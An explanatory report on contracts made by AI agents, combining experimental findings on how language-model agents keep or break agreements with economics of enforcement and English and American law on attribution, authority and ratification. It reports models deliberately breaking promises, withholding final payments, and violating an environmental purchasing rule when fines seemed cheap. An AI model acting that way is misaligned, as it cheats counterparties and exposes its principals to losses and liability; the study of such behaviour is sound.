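Six models played this version, each against a copy of itself. Without a contract, players broke 32% of these promises on average. The rate was 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 94% for Qwen-3-30B, a small open-weight model, so the average is a poor guide to any one model. Players had a particular incentive to refuse on boards where they controlled the squares next to the goal, because once they had secured their own path, they no longer needed their partner.

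The automatic contract, which listed the squares each player would pay for, was the most successful of the three enforced contracts. Both players reached the goal in 79% of games with this contract, compared with 60% without a contract.

On boards where only one player needed help, this contract raised the weaker player's average score by 68%. The stronger player's score did not change significantly, although it could have demanded something for its help. The models often settled for an equal number of squares each, even when one side had a much stronger bargaining position. This helps the weaker player, but the stronger player's principal might reasonably question why its agent agreed to the contract.

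The contract to share points, which would have let the weaker player trade points for help, hardly changed the players' combined score. On 39% of the unequal boards, only one player was due to receive points from the other.

On boards where each player needed the other, the plain-English contract, which a judge model interprets, led to worse results than no contract. Both players finished in 46% of games with it, compared with 61% without a contract and 79% with the automatic one. Players with the plain-English contract seem to have treated an incomplete agreement as if it settled everything. Under both kinds of contract, the agreed terms covered about 2.6 squares per game, but the players needed four chips from each other in total, so they had to arrange the rest as they went along. Players with a plain-English contract accepted half as many of these further arrangements, and when they declined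 one, they nearly always cited the contract as the reason. The judge was highly accurate, so poor enforcement was not the cause. Enforcement can't correct this kind of mistake, because it only applies the terms the players agreed to.

Most of these results come from one game per board for each model, and most of the models were older or smaller. The large differences between kinds of contract are therefore more informative than the exact percentages.

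### Repeat business and reputation

Informal enforcement works only if agents punish a breach and the prospect of punishment changes what others do. ContractSim offers evidence on the first condition. When the exploitative partner broke the contract first, the models stopped performing their side of it in at least 89% of games. Some were slow to react. Claude Opus 5, playing a caterer, lost about $20 on average buying ingredients for a customer who never paid.

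Whether punishment deters depends on how much future business is at stake. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* gives a condition for two parties who deal with each other repeatedly and stop cooperating for good after any breach. Let R be what a party earns from an honest deal, T what it earns by cheating an honest partner, and P what it earns once cooperation has collapsed. Keeping the contract pays if

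δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P),

where δ is the weight the party gives to the next deal compared with the present one. The data provider in the first section earned $1,500 from an honest sale and $2,000 by taking the money and sending nothing. If it earns nothing after trade ends, the threshold is 500/2,000, or 0.25. The provider should therefore deliver if it sees at least a 25% chance of another such sale each time. The proof assumes that both sides always find out about a breach. It also fails if the provider can come back under a new name.

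There is an argument for keeping a contract even when the parties will never meet again. If a customer can tell in advance whether a caterer will perform, a caterer that is firmly set on performing will get contracts that a cheat would not. The same paper proves this and suggests that AI agents might be able to predict each other, either from past conduct or by simulating each other's behaviour. However, the proof applies only if a breach leaves the victim worse off than having no deal. A caterer that loses only its last payment may still profit from the whole job, so it might sign even if it foresaw the breach. The argument therefore doesn't rule out breaches like GPT-5.6 Sol's habit of withholding the final payment.

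Tewolde and colleagues measured how much repetition and reputation increase cooperation. In CoopEval, a score of 0% means that the players earned what they would get if everyone defected, and 100% means that they earned what full cooperation would bring. The models averaged 7% with no mechanism to support cooperation, and 59% when the same players met repeatedly with an 80% chance of another round. Mediation reached 70% and contracts 80%, but both bind the players once they have agreed. The 59% is a respectable result for informal enforcement, since repetition binds nobody.

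In the simulated population where more profitable models spread, repetition scored 99%, nearly as much as contracts. Much of the earlier shortfall evidently came from pairings with models that played badly.

Reputation did much worse. In this version, players changed partners every round but could see a new partner's recent record. The average score was 32%, and it fell to 23% when players could also see how the partner's earlier partners had behaved. Deployed agents that shop around will also mostly meet strangers. If these results carry over, people who rely on ratings to keep agents in a marketplace honest may be disappointed.

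In principle, the extra history should help. Suppose agent A refuses to cooperate with B because B has cheated others. A's record now contains a defection, and a third agent that sees only this record may punish A for doing the right thing. With a fuller history, the third agent could see that B deserved it. The models did not use the history this way. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round, but they also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. When the researchers lowered the chance of another round, cooperation under reputation tended to rise, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

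Tewolde and colleagues suggest that constantly changing partners makes it easier to get away with cheating, and that a few defectors may be enough to spoil cooperation for everyone. They also note a contrasting result from an earlier experiment, in which people tended to give more when reciprocity was indirect.

### Commitments with a way out

A commitment can also bind for a while and then let a party leave. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) compares commitments with different exit rights in a simulation called FRAIL. In its bank-run game, fifteen depositors each decide every round whether to keep their money in a bank. If they all stay, the bank can pay everyone back with interest. If many withdraw, it has to sell its investments at a loss and may fail, so a depositor who expects others to withdraw wants to do so first. In a second game, eight lenders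 have made loans to one borrower that come due at different times. In a third, a crowdfunding project launches only if backers pledge enough money by the deadline.

Fu and colleagues ran every game five times with each of seven models. In every run, copies of a single model played all the roles. The table gives the share of the 35 runs that succeeded.

| Type of commitment | Bank survives | Borrower repays everyone | Project launches |
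|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 17% | 77% |
| Paid promise to stay, with no early exit | 54% | 51% | 97% |
| Unpaid promise to stay, with exit after one round's notice | 71% | 63% | 86% |
| Coalition of participants, with exit after notice and no return | 74% | 57% | 86% |

The promise with no exit was the most binding of the three, but it did worst in the bank and loan games. This doesn't prove looser commitments are better, because the arrangements also differed in who organised them, whether they offered payment, and what participants could learn about each other. Fu and colleagues attribute much of the difference to cost. The payments the bank promised added to its debts, so it offered them sparingly and fewer depositors committed. When more than 45% of the money was committed within three rounds, 82% of trials succeeded, compared with 37% when the share was 10% or less. Agents already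 inclined to stay may have been quicker to commit, which would explain part of that gap.

Models differed greatly here too. With Claude Sonnet 5 in every role, the bank failed in all five runs without commitments and survived in all five with a coalition. With GPT-5.6 Terra, it failed in all ten runs.

FRAIL doesn't test whether agents keep their word, because the program blocked any withdrawal of committed money. But it does suggest that enforcement doesn't have to bind a party for the whole length of an agreement. Even when an agent could leave a promise with one round's notice, the promise was enough to steady the other agents, provided that the program enforced it until the notice ran out.

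### Would newer models behave differently?

None of these four studies reports results for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the strongest public models in early December 2026. ContractSim and FRAIL used recent models, though often smaller or cheaper ones. CoopEval's models date from 2024 and 2025.

More capable models will probably make fewer of the planning errors that caused most of Gemini 3.6 Flash's breaches as a caterer. There is less reason to expect fewer deliberate breaches. When cooperating gained them nothing, GPT-4o, the oldest model in CoopEval, still cooperated about half the time in most of the games, while the newer models almost always defected. But GPT-4o also did worst under mediation and contracts, where the newer Gemini models did well. With only six models, this is weak evidence of a trend, but it fits the effect of the extra instructions in ContractSim. Capable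 agents seem to respond strongly to the incentives they know about, so they may be reliable partners only when a breach would leave them worse off.

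## How reliable and how severe must enforcement be?

The threat of enforcement deters a breach only if the sanction, multiplied by the chance of paying it, is greater than the gain from the breach. A simulator always collects the fines in a formal contract, but in the real world the injured party may collect nothing, and a court may refuse to award the sum the contract specifies.

### An uncertain fine in the Prisoner's Dilemma

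Christoffersen and colleagues use a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. Suppose an agent that defects owes the other a fine F, but the other collects it only with probability p.

Against a cooperator, an agent gets −1 by cooperating and, on average, −pF by defecting. Against a defector, it gets −3 + pF on average by cooperating. If it defects as well, the two fines cancel on average and it gets −2. In both cases, cooperating is better if

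pF > 1.

An agent gains 1 by defecting, so a fine of 1.5 deters it only if p, the chance that the fine is collected, is above 2/3. Recovery in the first section took six steps, each with a 90% chance of success, so p was about 53%. At that p, the expected fine is about 0.8, which is less than the gain from defecting, so both agents defect, as they would without a contract.

Courts may not do much better than that. *The Complementarity between Trust and Contract Enforcement* (Bartling, Fehr and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2008 estimate that lenders using the legal system against borrowers unwilling to repay recover 60.4 cents on the dollar in Switzerland, 57 in Germany and 45.3 in Italy. These are average shares of a debt, not probabilities, but the distinction doesn't matter to an agent that cares only about its average payment. The fine would have to exceed 1.75 at the German rate and 2.2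 at the Italian rate.

A larger fine makes up for a low p only if the defector can pay it. Lawyers call a party "judgment-proof" if it has too little money for a judgment to matter. The table compares a defector that can pay any fine with one that has only 1.2 to lose.

| Fine in the contract | Chance of collection needed if the defector can pay in full | Chance needed if the defector has only 1.2 |
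|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | No chance is high enough | No chance is high enough |
| 1.5 | Above 67% | Above 83% |
| 2 | Above 50% | Above 83% |
| 100 | Above 1% | Above 83% |

Every fine above 1.2 has the same effect on the poorer defector. If it has less than 1, no fine deters it, even if the other side is certain to collect everything it has. An operator can arrange this by trading through a company with an almost empty account, unless the counterparty insists on escrow.

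Suing also costs money. Suppose the fine is 1.5 and the injured agent would collect it 80% of the time, for an average award of 1.2. If the lawsuit costs 1.3, the agent loses money on average by suing. A defector that knows this can ignore the contract, even though pF is above 1. The startup in the first section had a claim for missing data worth about $580 on average, so its threat to sue isn't credible if the case would cost $600. A large company might still sue at a loss to discourage its other suppliers from cheating, but a one-off buyer has no such reason.

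In the Prisoner's Dilemma, deterrence fails abruptly when pF drops below 1, because an agent can only cooperate or defect. It fails more gradually when an agent can choose how much to cheat. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) examines language-model sellers who lose reputation, and therefore sales, when buyers complain. The system forgives a few complaints because some are mistaken. A perfectly calculating seller would lie just enough to stay within that limit. The harm it could do rose from 0.023 to 0.088 on the paper's scale when the chance of detecting a lie fell to 30%.

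Real language models instructed to exploit the allowance lied so often that their reputations collapsed. They still did about twice as much harm under a rule that punished sellers only when complaints crossed a threshold as under rules that responded continuously, because they could make sales before complaints crossed the threshold again.

### What a court would award

For breach of contract, English and American courts usually award expectation damages, the sum that puts the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept the contract. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that cooperates while the other defects gets −3 instead of the −1 it expected, so its damages are 2. If both defect, each has lost 1 and the claims cancel. Damages of 2 make cooperation the dominant choice if p is above 1/2, so an ordinary court award works with less certain enforcement than the contract's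 fine of 1.5 requires.

This works because the defector gains only 1 while the other agent loses 2. In general, expectation damages deter a breach if p is greater than the gain from the breach divided by the loss it causes. The data provider in the first section saves $500 by sending nothing, and the startup goes without data worth $3,000. Any chance of recovery above one in six therefore deters the provider, if the startup can prove the full $3,000 loss.

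Refusing to pay is much harder to deter with damages. A customer who withholds the last $30 from a caterer gains exactly what the caterer loses, so damages of $30 deter the customer only if the caterer is certain to collect them. At a 90% chance of recovery, the customer still expects to come out about $3 ahead, though interest and court fees may reduce that a little. GPT-5.6 Sol typically breached this way in the ContractSim catering game. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* suggests that institutional incentives may be needed for small, late breaches like this, because the victim has nothing left to withhold in return.

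But not every breach is worth deterring. Suppose the provider's own source raises its prices, and preparing the data now costs $4,000 instead of $500. Delivering the data, which is worth $3,000 to the startup, would waste $1,000. If the provider pays $3,000 in damages instead, it loses $1,000 on the deal rather than $2,000, and the startup is as well off as if the data had arrived. Economists call this an efficient breach. A fine of $20,000 would have forced the provider to deliver at a loss or pay the startup to release it from the contract.

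Expectation damages lead the provider to the right decision only if it expects to pay them in full. If it expects to pay 57% of them, it will break the contract whenever the data costs more than $1,710 to prepare, even though the contract is worth keeping until that cost reaches $3,000.

### Why courts refuse large penalties

The parties could try to correct for this by agreeing on a larger sum in advance. At a recovery rate of 57%, damages of about $5,260 would make the provider take the full $3,000 loss into account. *The Institutional Window* (2026), a formal model of how service firms back their work with liability, sets the same minimum for the agreed sum, which is the loss divided by the probability of establishing fault. But the sum can't usefully exceed what the firm can pay, what the law allows, or the multiple of the loss that courts will tolerate. If courts tolerate 1.5 times the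 loss, the customer needs at least a two-thirds chance of establishing fault. Below that, the firm has to make its faults easier to prove or find an instrument that the rules on penalties don't cover.

American courts enforce an agreed sum for breach only if it is reasonable. Under New York's statute on sales of goods, *Liquidation or Limitation of Damages; Deposits* (New York State Senate), reasonableness depends on the anticipated or actual harm, the difficulty of proving the loss, and the inconvenience of getting an adequate remedy some other way. An unreasonably large sum is "void as a penalty". The Court of Appeals of Washington (1989) quotes a similar rule for contracts in general from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American law. The reason, according to Ohio's Supreme Court in *Lake Ridge Academy v. Carney*, is that the sole purpose of contract damages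 is to compensate.

In formal contracting, every agent has accepted the fine, but a court may still refuse to enforce it. Akin Gump's *Parties Cannot Waive California's Prohibition on Unenforceable Penalties* describes a borrower who settled with a lender and waived the right to contest the agreed damages. The trial court found that the damages bore no rational relationship to the lender's likely loss and refused to enforce the waiver.

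English law leaves more room for deterrence. In *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that a sum is a penalty if it is "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" of the injured party in having the contract kept. In a case decided at the same time, the court upheld, by six to one, an £85 charge on a driver who had overstayed the two-hour limit in a retail car park by almost an hour. The charge went beyond any loss, but the court allowed it because the landowners had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces free for shoppers. According to the Estates Gazette law report of the judgment, however, nobody has a proper interest in simply punishing the other side. The rule also applies to forfeited deposits, which matters if agents have to put down money before they trade.

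A court in either country might well refuse to enforce the fine in the forcing contract behind the theorem on formal contracts. The fine is R_max/(1 − γ). If rewards are at most 1 per step and γ is 0.99, the value Christoffersen and colleagues used in their experiments, it comes to 100 for a single deviation, however little harm the deviation did. The parties could reply that they need a large fine because most breaches go undetected. The English test may leave some room for this argument, but neither country's rule expressly lets the parties divide the loss by p, the probability of detection.

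Most contracts don't need such a large fine. The theorem's fine has to work in every possible game, but the parties to a single transaction can set theirs just high enough to outweigh the gain from breaking that contract.

Very large fines would also fall on honest parties. The honest scripted caterer in ContractSim failed in 2.8% of games. With a $10,000 fine for each failure, it would expect to lose $280 per job, more than the customer's $200 budget. No honest caterer could afford to sign, but a judgment-proof one could because it would never pay the fine.

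### Breaches that nobody can prove

For some breaches, p is zero. The startup may be able to tell from long experience that the provider took little care over its data, but be unable to convince a judge. Such a breach is observable to both parties but not verifiable, and no fine can deter it because the expected fine is zero, however large the fine itself.

Contracts that leave such things out are called incomplete, and they are normal. Kessler and Leider (2011), in *Norms and Contracting*, give the usual explanations: it costs money to write terms, outsiders can't verify some outcomes, and people don't foresee everything that may happen. AI agents could reduce the first problem, because they can draft a long contract for almost nothing. But a longer contract doesn't help a judge assess how much care the provider took. Agents also may not write more complete contracts, since those in ContractSim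 left out even simple fallback clauses.

Unenforceable terms can still influence people. Kessler and Leider had anonymous pairs play four games in which each player could benefit the other at their own expense. One type of contract required both players to choose at least a fairly low minimum action. Another was an unenforceable "handshake" agreement to take the action that was best for the pair. The handshake moved behaviour substantially towards the best joint outcome in all four games, and adding the enforceable minimum often improved little on it. Kessler and Leider think that an agreement creates a norm that people dislike breaking.

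The breaches in ContractSim suggest that AI agents with instructions to maximise profit don't share this dislike to the same degree.

### Who feels the sanction?

A court judgment takes money from the principal, so the agent may keep behaving as before unless the principal changes its instructions, trains it further or switches to another model.

Whoever controls the agent or the marketplace can also sanction the agent more directly. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes negative rewards for agents that are still learning. For language-model agents, it suggests rejecting forbidden outputs, limiting what they may do, or excluding them from the network, with harsher measures for repeated violations.

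Changing the instructions is the easiest option for a principal, but mentioning a fine can make matters worse. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant, with instructions to keep costs down. An environmental regulation required certified suppliers for large purchases, and the cheapest certified supplier cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. Some prompts mentioned no penalty. Others described a fine of $2,400 with an unlikely audit, $4,800 with a possible audit, or $7,200 with a likely audit.

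A company that cares only about money gains $2,400 by breaking the rule. The smallest fine can't deter it unless an audit is certain, and the largest deters it if the chance of a fine is above one in three. Gemini 3 Flash behaved much like such a company. It always complied when the prompt stated the requirement without a penalty, but its compliance fell to 34% with the small fine and returned to 100% with the large one. Gemma 4 fell from 100% to 48% with the small fine. Five of the twelve models complied every time in both conditions, so not all models treated the fine as a price.

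Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a well-known study of daycare centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine. An agent that treats damages as a price is also following the theory of efficient breach. This is harmless if the damages cover the whole loss and the injured party is sure to get them. Otherwise, a principal who wants its agent to keep contracts may do better to tell it to keep them without mentioning the amount of damages. Okamoto and colleagues give similar advice for models that respond as Gemini did.

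Other parts of the prompt could outweigh the fine. When the company's board had ordered the agent to put cost first, five models almost never complied, whatever the size of the fine. By contrast, with a low penalty and a more neutrally worded rule, news that another company had been fined raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance from 8% to 92%. A principal that has never been fined can therefore still influence its agent by telling it about another company's fine.

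Compliance also varied widely between models, from 43.5% to 89.5% when averaged over the different wordings and fines. Neither benchmark scores nor the developers' descriptions of their training predicted which models would comply most often. The figures for single conditions are rough, because each rests on at most 25 runs. The experiment also tested a regulation rather than a contract, mostly on models that anyone can download. Still, it shows that a principal can't assume the threat of a lawsuit will deter its agent just because it deters the principal.

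Dividing a sanction between several parties may not improve deterrence. An AI agent can't pay a fine, but its principal and the company that supplied it could share one. *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?* (2025) analyses human teams, each with a manager and a contestant. If the expected fine is low, moving part of it from the contestant to the manager can lead everyone to cheat. When fines are high, sharing them never increases cheating.

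### How people trade when enforcement is weak

Experiments with people test how much enforcement a market needs. Bartling and colleagues had 629 participants, mostly students in Zurich, trade in markets of seven buyers and ten sellers. A buyer offered a price and requested a quality from 1 to 9. Higher quality cost the seller more but gave the buyer a better chance of a valuable product. Nobody could enforce quality, because the buyer saw only how the product turned out, which depended partly on luck.

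The researchers varied whether buyers had to pay the price they promised and whether traders kept the same identity between rounds. They also varied trust by showing some buyers, before trading, results from an earlier market in which sellers had rewarded high prices with high quality, and showing others results from one in which sellers had not. The table gives the average quality sellers delivered.

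| Enforcement | Buyers with low trust | Buyers with high trust |
|---|---|---|
| Price not binding, identities change | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Price binding, identities change | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Price binding, identities fixed | 3.3 | 5.5 |

When nothing was binding, buyers made generous offers but paid the promised price in only 11% to 13% of deals. Sellers soon stopped believing them, and trust made no difference. Making the price binding helped only trusting buyers, and the benefit faded as they learned that many sellers took the money and delivered poor quality. With fixed identities, buyers could return to sellers who had served them well, and the benefit of trust lasted until the final rounds.

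In another version, every buyer could see how every seller's products had turned out. Distrustful buyers then did about as well as trusting buyers had done with fixed identities alone. Among people, a shared record can apparently substitute for trust. The language models in CoopEval used such records much less effectively, so the result may not apply to markets where AI agents choose their own partners.

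Outside the laboratory, people sometimes keep their agreements without courts to enforce them. *Contract enforcement in a stateless economy* (Mehmood, Marinichev and colleagues, 2026) studied betting on credit at a racecourse in Pakistan. Gambling is illegal there, so no court will collect the debts, and a day's bets typically added up to about a month's income. Over 70% of losing bettors nevertheless repaid in full, and another 17% repaid part. Violence doesn't seem to explain this, since fewer than 1% of bettors on the usual terms feared it.

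Under the usual terms, a bettor who defaulted at one betting station could no longer bet on credit there, but could still do so at the other eleven. The researchers randomly assigned some bettors to stricter terms. Threatening to put defaulters' names on a notice board raised the rate of full repayment by 7 percentage points, and threatening both that and a ban on credit at all twelve stations raised it by 10. Giving bettors an extra week to pay, with no new threat, raised it by 5. Some of those who defaulted under the usual terms were evidently short of cash rather than dishonest, and a harsher penalty would not have enabled them to pay.

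The bettors were mostly strangers to one another, but the club recorded their names and national identity numbers before they bet, so a defaulter could not easily come back as a new customer. The province also had no other racecourse of that size to go to instead.

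## Whom does a contract made by AI agents bind?

A contract between two AI agents normally binds the people or companies that use them, even if nobody read the terms. This has been the rule under American statutes for about 25 years, and English courts would probably reach the same result by applying older rules. It is less clear which terms apply when the agents sent each other different ones, or whether a company that keeps what its agent bought without authority must accept the whole contract.

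### Contracts that nobody read

Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025). Under section 14, "electronic agents" can form a contract with each other even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the result. The Act's official comments give the example of a carmaker whose computer orders parts when stocks run low, and a supplier whose computer confirms the order and processes the shipment. Neither company can later argue that there was no contract because no person intended one, since the intention, according to the comments, "flows from the programing and use of the machine".

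Section 9 attributes an electronic record or signature to a person if it was that person's act, and the comments treat what a person's software does as that person's act. A purchase order is therefore attributed to a firm's owner whether she types her name on it, an employee types it for her, or her computer adds it automatically. The supplier still has to prove that the order came from her system, for instance by showing that it carried her firm's digital key, and she can reply that a hacker sent it.

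UETA removes only one objection to the contract. Section 14 leaves the terms of the contract to whatever law would otherwise apply. If two agents agree on a sale of widgets for next Tuesday but never mention a quantity, a court will generally refuse to enforce the deal, as it would if two people had made the same mistake by email.

Proskauer sees two weaknesses in the Act's reasoning. First, the comments assume that the software's developer and its user want the same thing. But a developer might program a shopping agent to favour a retailer that pays the developer, while the user wants the best value. Proskauer doubts that this alone would free the user from the purchase, though a worse conflict of interest might raise harder questions. Second, the comments hold users responsible on the ground that a tool has no will of its own, and this reason may be less convincing as agents become more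 autonomous. The drafters did foresee software that could learn and devise its own instructions, and they left courts free to interpret "electronic agent" accordingly.

New York has its own law on electronic signatures but no express rule on electronic agents, so a court there might turn to the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000. Under the Act's provision in the U.S. Code, *General rule of validity* (2010), a court can't reject a contract solely because electronic agents helped to form it, as long as their actions are "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The provision doesn't define when an action is attributable, so a New York judge would have to decide that from general contract and agency law, perhaps with UETA as a guide. The result would probably be the same as in other states, but a company would have more room to argue that its agent's deal doesn't bind it.

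### The UN's model law

The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting offers other countries similar rules. The UN's trade law commission adopted it in July 2024, and the General Assembly recommended it to all states that December. It is a template, so it governs a contract only if the state whose law applies has enacted it. States can change the text or leave out the optional parts.

Article 5 stops a court from refusing to enforce a contract on the "sole ground" that no person reviewed or intervened in its formation, but a court can still refuse on other grounds. In the guide published with the Model Law, UNCITRAL (2025) mentions contracts that themselves require a human to carry out a particular step. Suppose the startup and the data provider from the first section had signed an earlier agreement that a manager must approve any purchase above $1,000. Despite Article 5, the startup could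 then object to the $2,000 purchase because no manager had approved it.

Article 6 applies the same principle to contracts written in computer code and to terms that depend on changing information. For example, two agents could agree on a price of 2% below the market rate at noon each day, and neither side could escape the contract merely because the price changes. Other law governs how a judge should interpret a contract written in code.

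Under Article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for deciding to whom an automated action is attributed. For example, a marketplace's rules might state that any order signed with a company's key counts as that company's order. If there is no such procedure, the action is attributed to the person "who uses the system for that purpose". UNCITRAL lists factors a court could use to identify that person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. The action is attributed to the user even if they didn't know what the system was doing at each step or didn't expect the outcome, although other rules may still protect a principal from an agent's unexpected actions.

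This rule suits agents that businesses rent. Earlier UNCITRAL texts assumed that a party or someone acting for it programmed or operated the system, but a startup today is more likely to subscribe to a purchasing agent that another company built and runs. Under Article 7 the startup would ordinarily be the buyer, because it used the agent to make the purchase. The Model Law doesn't cover any claim the startup may have against the agent's supplier, and that claim may not be worth much. Proskauer found that the terms for early AI devices of this kind disclaimed responsibility for what the products did and required users to pay for claims arising from their use. The startup may therefore owe the seller the full price and have nobody to recover it from.

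### Agreement without understanding

English law has no equivalent of section 14. It uses an objective test of agreement, set out in *Smith v Hughes* (1871), under which the parties have agreed if a reasonable person would think, from what they said and did, that they meant to make a contract. This helps a party that relies on an AI agent's messages, because nobody has to look for an intention inside the software. Holder and McDonald (2026), in *The impact of agentic AI on English contract law*, think that the test may accommodate offers and acceptances from AI, provided the system stays within limits set by people who intend to make contracts.

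It is less clear whom a deal binds when no human on either side has read the terms. According to a leading textbook, it is difficult to speak of a "meeting of minds" when neither party knows what it has agreed to. Businesses have exchanged automatic orders for decades, but those systems followed fixed rules that somebody had written, so a lawyer could trace each order back to a human decision. An AI agent can negotiate a clause that nobody at either company has considered.

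Not knowing a contract's terms has rarely been enough to escape it, however. In *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934), the English courts held a café owner to the small print on an order form that she had signed without reading. She knew that she was ordering a cigarette machine, whereas a company whose agent trades overnight may not know that a particular deal exists. But the company knows that it has sent out software to make deals, and the other company expects those deals to be binding. An English court could reasonably find that this shows enough intention to be bound.

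A greater practical difficulty is authority. The law firm Pinsent Masons advises retailers that under English law, a contract made through an agent binds the principal only if the agent acted within its actual or apparent authority. Actual authority is what the principal has allowed the agent to do, and apparent authority is what the principal's own conduct leads others to believe it has allowed. If a shop privately tells a cashier not to sell an item and the cashier sells it anyway, the shop usually can't cancel the sale, because the customer had every reason to think the cashier could sell it. Similarly, a company that registers an AI agent with a supplier as its buyer would find it hard to rely on a spending limit it never disclosed.

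The rules on an agent's authority were made for human agents, and they fit awkwardly with the idea that AI is a tool. If a purchasing agent is simply a tool, whatever it orders is its user's order, and its authority is irrelevant. If courts treat it like an employee, the seller may have to show that it had authority. That could be difficult if the task has passed through a chain of agents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) describes a related problem with card payments, where merchants may block agents if there is no accepted way to prove that the cardholder authorised the purchase.

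The law professor James Toomey objects to the whole approach, in an argument that Hoffman summarises in *Agentic...Zombies?*. If one language model offers 1,000 widgets for $1,000 and another replies that they have a deal, a strict objective test would seem to find a contract. Toomey considers that conclusion "rather profoundly out to lunch". On one view of language, the models' words have no meaning because nobody is using them to communicate, just as a sentence formed by chance in the clouds would have no meaning. The usual reasons for enforcing promises, such as protecting people who relied on them, also depend on people's minds. Toomey concludes that what the parties meant does matter, and that the objective test is really a rule of evidence. Courts look at outward signs because people lie about what they meant.

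Hoffman agrees with much of this theory but thinks Toomey's example is too easy, because neither model acts for anyone. Toomey accepts that people can agree in advance to be bound by a model's output. Most disputes will probably fall between these cases, with a principal who authorised the agent to trade but knew nothing about the particular deal. Hoffman argues that refusing to enforce such deals would hurt a supplier that has already shipped the goods. It would also let a company keep the bargains it liked and disown the rest by blaming its agent. This makes Toomey's theory a poor guide for commerce, even if it is right about two unattended chatbots.

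### Keeping what the agent bought

A company whose agent exceeded its authority can become bound later if it ratifies what the agent did. DeMott's *Ratification* defines ratification as the principal's expression of assent to an earlier unauthorised act. The law then treats the agent as if it had been authorised from the start. For example, an employee might buy a van for a business without permission. If the owner of the business finds out, keeps the van and uses it for deliveries, she can't refuse to pay on the ground that she never approved the purchase.

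Hoffman describes a scenario from his paper with McCormack in which a company gives an AI purchasing agent broad authority. Over a weekend, the agent completes 12,000 transactions with hundreds of suppliers. Because of a configuration error, it accepts a clause requiring the company to cover certain losses its suppliers incur. On Monday, the staff accept the goods and pay the invoices as usual. The suppliers can argue that by doing so the company ratified the purchases, including a clause that no employee has seen.

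Checking the contracts first would have been impractical, because one person would need 400 hours to read 12,000 contracts at two minutes each. Sending everything back would stop the business. If, hypothetically, the clause led to a $5,000 claim on one purchase in a hundred, the company would owe $600,000. A human buyer who misunderstood the company's policy might have accepted only a few such clauses before a colleague noticed.

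Whether the suppliers would win depends on what the company had to know. Hoffman expects a company that pleads ignorance to face the doctrine of wilful blindness, under which people can't protect themselves by deliberately avoiding the facts. But the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.7 Ratification*, which covers federal courts in the western United States, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" to approve the acts, made with "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events". Under that instruction, a company that knew about the goods but not the clause would have a good defence. However, state law governs most contract disputes, so the instruction doesn't settle how much the company had to know.

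The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a companion to the Restatement of Contracts, takes a position between the two. A principal that didn't know the material facts can escape ratification only if it also didn't realize that it was missing them. The company in Hoffman's example would struggle to show this if it had deliberately let the agent accept contracts that nobody would read. It would have a better case if it had told the agent to refuse such clauses and checked a sample of the contracts.

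The company might instead argue that software can't be an agent, so there is nothing to ratify. The American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatement, describes a case in which five companies were accused of ratifying an unlawful text message sent by a marketing firm. The Ninth Circuit rejected the claim because the firm was not their agent. This argument would probably help the company little in a state with UETA. If the purchasing agent is only a tool, section 9 makes its orders the company's own from the outset, and the company would have to rely on the rules about mistakes instead.

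McCormack and Hoffman consider ratification dangerous at this scale because judges developed it for human salesclerks and their supervisors, who could be expected to notice what they were accepting. Sellers have less reason to worry about it, and Pinsent Masons advises retailers to cover authority and ratification in their standard terms, which would make it harder for a customer to keep the goods but reject the contract. Stern and Greenwood add that a customer who has a chance to correct an agent's error but doesn't has arguably adopted the purchase as final.

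### What courts have decided

The case that lawyers most often cite in this debate, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), involved a chatbot and a human customer rather than a contract between AI agents. The airline's chatbot told the customer that he could apply for a discounted bereavement fare after buying his ticket, which the airline's published policy did not allow. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was legally distinct from the airline and responsible for its own actions, according to the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin. A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to compensate him.

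The tribunal based its decision on negligent misrepresentation, which makes a business liable for carelessly giving a customer false information that the customer relies on. It did not have to decide whether the chatbot had made or changed a contract. The case is useful against a company that tries to disown its software's statements, but it doesn't show that two AI agents can bind their principals to terms that nobody has read.

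In October 2025, Davis Wright Tremaine wrote that courts had not yet applied the common law of agency to autonomous AI systems. Total Retail's *Agent Provocateur* discusses whether a retailer can keep shopping agents off its website, a separate question that disputes about these agents have also raised. A retailer may be entitled to exclude an agent and still have a binding contract for goods the agent bought before the retailer noticed it.

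### Two agents with different standard terms

With so few judgments to go on, lawyers disagree about whether the existing rules are adequate. Zhai (2026) concludes in *Autonomous systems* that no special legal regime is needed for the legal status of AI systems, the validity of the contracts they form or their unexpected outputs. Patel (2026), in *Contracting By Agent*, also expects courts to apply existing rules to new facts. Holder and McDonald think English law will need some targeted legislation as well as new case law. McCormack and Hoffman want the companies that build these markets to design the legal infrastructure themselves and, according to AAA-ICDR, don't expect ordinary market forces to produce it.

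Suppose a brewery's agent orders valves for $5,000. The order includes the brewery's standard terms, which make the manufacturer liable for any loss that a defective valve causes. The manufacturer's agent confirms the order and attaches its own standard terms, which limit the manufacturer's liability to the price of the valves. Neither agent comments on the difference. The brewery installs the valves, and one fails and ruins $60,000 worth of beer.

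The two companies have a contract, and the statutes described above make it easy to identify them as the parties but don't determine whose terms apply. To decide that, a court would use the rules it already applies when companies' employees exchange printed forms without reading them.

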